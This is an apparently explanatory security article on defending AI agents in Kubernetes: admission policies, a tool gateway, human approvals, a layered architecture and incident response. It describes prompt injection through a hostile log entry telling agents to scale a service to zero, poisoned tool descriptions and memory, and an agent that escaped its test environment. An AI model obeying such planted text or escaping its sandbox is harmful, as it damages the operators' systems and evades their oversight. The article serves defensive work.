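A Kubernetes role that lets an agent change how many copies of a program run can't stop the agent from choosing zero. An admission policy can, because the API server uses it to check the content of a change before accepting it. It still applies the policy if an attacker steals a token and bypasses the agent's other controls. However, admission policies don't cover read-only requests, so they would not stop an attacker from reading the shop's passwords.

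The policy also has to match the right accounts. The sample policy in the October paper applies only to accounts in the agents' namespace, but in the full design, agents can't contact the API server. Tool servers in another namespace make the requests for them. The paper's list of components says the policies should match both agents and tools, but a team that copied only the sample would leave the tools' requests unchecked. Requests that use impersonation would need their own rule, because the API server evaluates them under the user's name.

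A tool gateway makes similar checks earlier. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks who is making each request, which tool they want and what they want it to do. The shop could let its agent restart the checkout service but not the payment service, even though both requests use the same tool. The gateway can also store a fingerprint of each tool's description when someone approves the tool, then block the tool if the description later changes. This would catch hidden instructions that an attacker adds to the description of a tool the shop already trusts.

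The gateway can limit how often an agent uses a tool. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX*, a Japanese report on attacks with these automated frameworks, describes how attackers used a business application's normal notification function to send a test email to more than 1,300 employees. A limit on recipients would have contained this even if nobody recognised the message as malicious. MITRE added a mitigation for such limits, Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption (AML.M0036), on 31 July.

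Each check adds some delay, and someone has to keep the gateway's rules consistent with the admission policy. The gateway also becomes a valuable target. Neither check can assess whether a permitted action is sensible, so an attacker could still have the agent restart the checkout service during peak traffic.

#### Human approval

The gateway can hold a request for a consequential action until a person approves it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the person sees who made the request, the stated reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The approval covers only that request and expires, so an attacker can't reuse it for something else.

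MITRE acknowledges that approvals take time and recommends matching them to the consequences of each action. Minor, repetitive tasks may need little oversight, while the most serious actions may need approval from several people. A related mitigation, Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data (AML.M0030), suggests asking for confirmation once untrusted text enters the model's input. At the shop, that would mean asking for confirmation on every ticket. The shop might reasonably allow automatic restarts of the checkout service and require approval for everything else.

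People who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. The model may also write the stated reason for a request, so a hijacked agent could give a convincing one. Approvers should rely on the request's arguments and preview instead.

### A reference architecture that nobody has reported attacking

Podala Narasimha combines these measures into seven layers: identity, authorisation and admission, isolation, network, tool mediation, data and secrets, and detection and response. Governance, which includes approvals and spending limits, applies across all of them.

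The design covers attackers who plant text, control a tool server, influence the code an agent writes, or have a low-privilege account inside the company. It also covers harmful mistakes that involve no attacker. It trusts the Kubernetes control plane, the node's kernel and container runtime, the policy engines, the gateway and the identity provider. It doesn't trust the model, the agent's program, anything the agent reads, tool descriptions from outside an approved registry, or code the agent generates.

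The table lists the paper's ten threats and the layers that Podala Narasimha considers the main defences against each.

| Threat | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Goal hijack through indirect prompt injection | Admission, tool mediation, data and secrets, governance |
| Tool misuse | Admission, tool mediation, governance |
| Confused deputy | Identity, admission |
| Malicious or altered tools | Tool mediation |
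| Untrusted code and container escape | Isolation, detection |
| Theft of data and credentials | Network, data and secrets |
| Memory poisoning | Data and secrets |
| Runaway actions | Tool mediation, detection, governance |
| One agent impersonating another | Tool mediation |
| Actions that nobody can trace | Identity, tool mediation, governance |

Tool mediation (the gateway) is a main defence against six of the ten threats and the only main defence against two of them, so a flaw in it would matter more than the number of layers suggests. The trusted parts can fail too, as the Kyverno flaw and this year's kernel flaws show.

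The design also divides the agent into two parts. The reader processes raw logs and tickets but can't make changes or external connections. The planner proposes actions but receives only the reader's structured summary. Suppose an attacker writes a log entry telling agents to shut down the checkout service by scaling it to zero copies. The reader passes this on as quoted data. If the planner proposes the change anyway, the gateway blocks it, and the admission policy should block it if the gateway fails.

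Even when the reader and planner are separated, a hijacked reader could still give the planner a false summary. For example, it could report that the checkout service had run out of memory when it hadn't, and the planner might then propose an unnecessary restart. Podala Narasimha accepts misleading summaries as a remaining risk and relies on human review to catch them.

How much an agent may do alone depends on the action and on where it happens, such as in staging, a copy of the system used for final tests.

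| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person must accept the change |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

InfoQ describes a different approach, in which an agent gains independence over four phases. It begins in shadow mode, which normally means people compare its suggestions with their own decisions before letting it act.

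Podala Narasimha reported no red-team exercise or other test of the October design under attack, and the paper gives no attack success rates or measurements of delay or cost. Its claim that the hostile log entry would have to defeat three independent controls is a prediction from the design. The mismatch between the sample admission policy and the tool servers' accounts shows how such a prediction could fail when someone builds the system.

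The paper proposes suitable tests. Researchers would place injections in logs, tickets and tool descriptions, then measure how often attacks succeed with no controls, with each layer alone and with all layers together. They would also switch off the upper layers to see whether the lower ones still stop attacks, and count the approvals each incident requires. Until someone publishes results from such tests, the design is best used as a checklist of controls.

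### How quickly defenders may have to act

On 30 October 2026, Google and its consultancy Mandiant published guidance on "machine-speed intrusions" in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends*. The guidance concerns attackers who use their own agents, not hijacked ones, but its timings still matter to the shop because such an attacker could obtain a token stolen from the shop's ticket agent.

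In one campaign, attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case, according to @IT. During one survey of AWS permissions, the log recorded 27 events in 23 seconds. The FBI has reported cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to privileged access in less than three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). The two sets of timings start at different points, so they aren't directly comparable.

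Human decisions can take longer than the fastest attack. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. That would leave defenders three hours in the four-hour case, but the decision would come 45 minutes too late in the 15-minute case. Companies in the Palo Alto survey needed 2.5 days to replace a compromised credential, which would be too slow in either case.

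Mandiant's recommendations therefore focus on limiting access beforehand. According to @IT, they include restricted management interfaces, short-lived credentials, minimal permissions, patching, separate networks and limits on how many messages business applications can send, along with monitoring for unusual activity. There is some direct evidence that such limits help. Several of the attackers' cloud requests failed because the stolen identities lacked permission, and security software on individual machines blocked some lateral movement.

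The shop can also decide in advance which responses to automate. Ending one suspicious session does little harm, because the customer only has to wait for an employee to answer the ticket. If the alert produced 100 false alarms in 10,000 sessions, automatically ending those sessions would delay 100 tickets. Shutting down the whole agent 100 times would be much harder to justify.

A decoy could make a full automatic shutdown more practical. The shop could create a fake password that no task requires and stop the agent if it reads that password. Help Net Security reports that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this kind of deception. Attackers who favour speed over stealth seem likely to trigger the decoy. An agent that legitimately lists every secret could trigger it too, which is another reason to remove the permission to list them.

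### How to respond to a compromised agent

If the ticket agent has leaked passwords, deleting its pod immediately would not be enough to contain the attack. Kubernetes would normally start a replacement with the same service account and settings, and the hostile ticket might still be in the queue. Deleting the pod invalidates the token tied to it, but the attacker could still use the copied passwords, any cloud credentials that had not yet expired, and any access keys or pods they had created. The deletion would also destroy evidence inside the container.

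The response therefore needs to cover everything the agent could reach, in roughly the following order.

#### Preserve the evidence

The team should copy the agent's trace, settings and memory, along with the container's files and the relevant Kubernetes and cloud logs. This is much faster if the company already sends its logs to a separate system. For companies that use Microsoft's cloud, Legal 500 lists sign-in, audit and security-monitoring records to keep, plus records of API activity, which exist only if the company had already turned them on.

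The attacker may still be active, so the team should isolate the pod with a network rule, which keeps the container intact while the team copies the files. Some network software leaves existing connections open when a new rule takes effect, so the team should test for this beforehand.

#### Stop the agent

Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, reduces the agent to zero copies, isolates it from the network and ends its gateway sessions. Reducing the agent to zero copies deletes the pod, so the shop should save the evidence first.

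According to Podala Narasimha, revoking the identity is enough to stop the agent even if its pod keeps running. This should be true if every action goes through the gateway or the API server. Revoking the identity would not affect passwords the attacker has already copied.

#### Revoke the credentials

The team should replace the agent's own credentials first, then every credential it could have read. This is safer than replacing only those the audit log shows it read, because the log might be incomplete. On AWS, an administrator can also make a role refuse all sessions that began before a chosen time, which cuts off stolen temporary credentials before they expire.

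This step is much faster when the reachable set is small. If each secret takes ten minutes to replace, one person would need six hours and 40 minutes to replace the deployment agent's 40 secrets, but only 20 minutes to replace two. With 40 secrets, the team should start with the three that open other resources. It also needs to know which programs use each secret, or changing one may cause an outage.

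The team then has to look for access that the attacker created, such as new keys, accounts and role permissions, because replacing the old passwords doesn't remove any of these.

#### Check memory and configuration

An attacker may have left instructions that a new copy of the agent would read. The team should compare the agent's settings, tools and tool descriptions with the last approved versions, and check any other agents that share those settings. MITRE recommends recording where each memory came from and keeping known-good versions, so a team can isolate or reverse suspicious changes (Memory Hardening, AML.M0031). Restoring an old version also removes legitimate memories saved since then.

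The team must also remove the hostile ticket from the queue, along with any notes the agent wrote for others, such as a false refund approval.

#### Rebuild and test

The shop can now start a new agent from a clean image, with a narrower role. If the attacker might have reached the node, the team should replace the node too. The team should then submit the same hostile ticket to an isolated copy of the new agent to see what it can still do. MITRE's AI Red Team mitigation (AML.M0035), added in July, recommends turning confirmed failures into recurring tests.

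WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, followed some of these steps after a security researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and entered an internal sales application. Help Net Security reports that the company blocked internet access to its internally developed tools, replaced the credentials of connected services and began using ARTEX to test its own systems. WorkOS acknowledged that it had been slow to detect the intrusion.

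Legal 500 warns that outside investigators may be unavailable during a surge of attacks, so companies should arrange help in advance. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to practise their response plans. The shop could time its rehearsals from the first alert to the last revoked credential and compare the result with the 15 minutes the fastest intruder needed.
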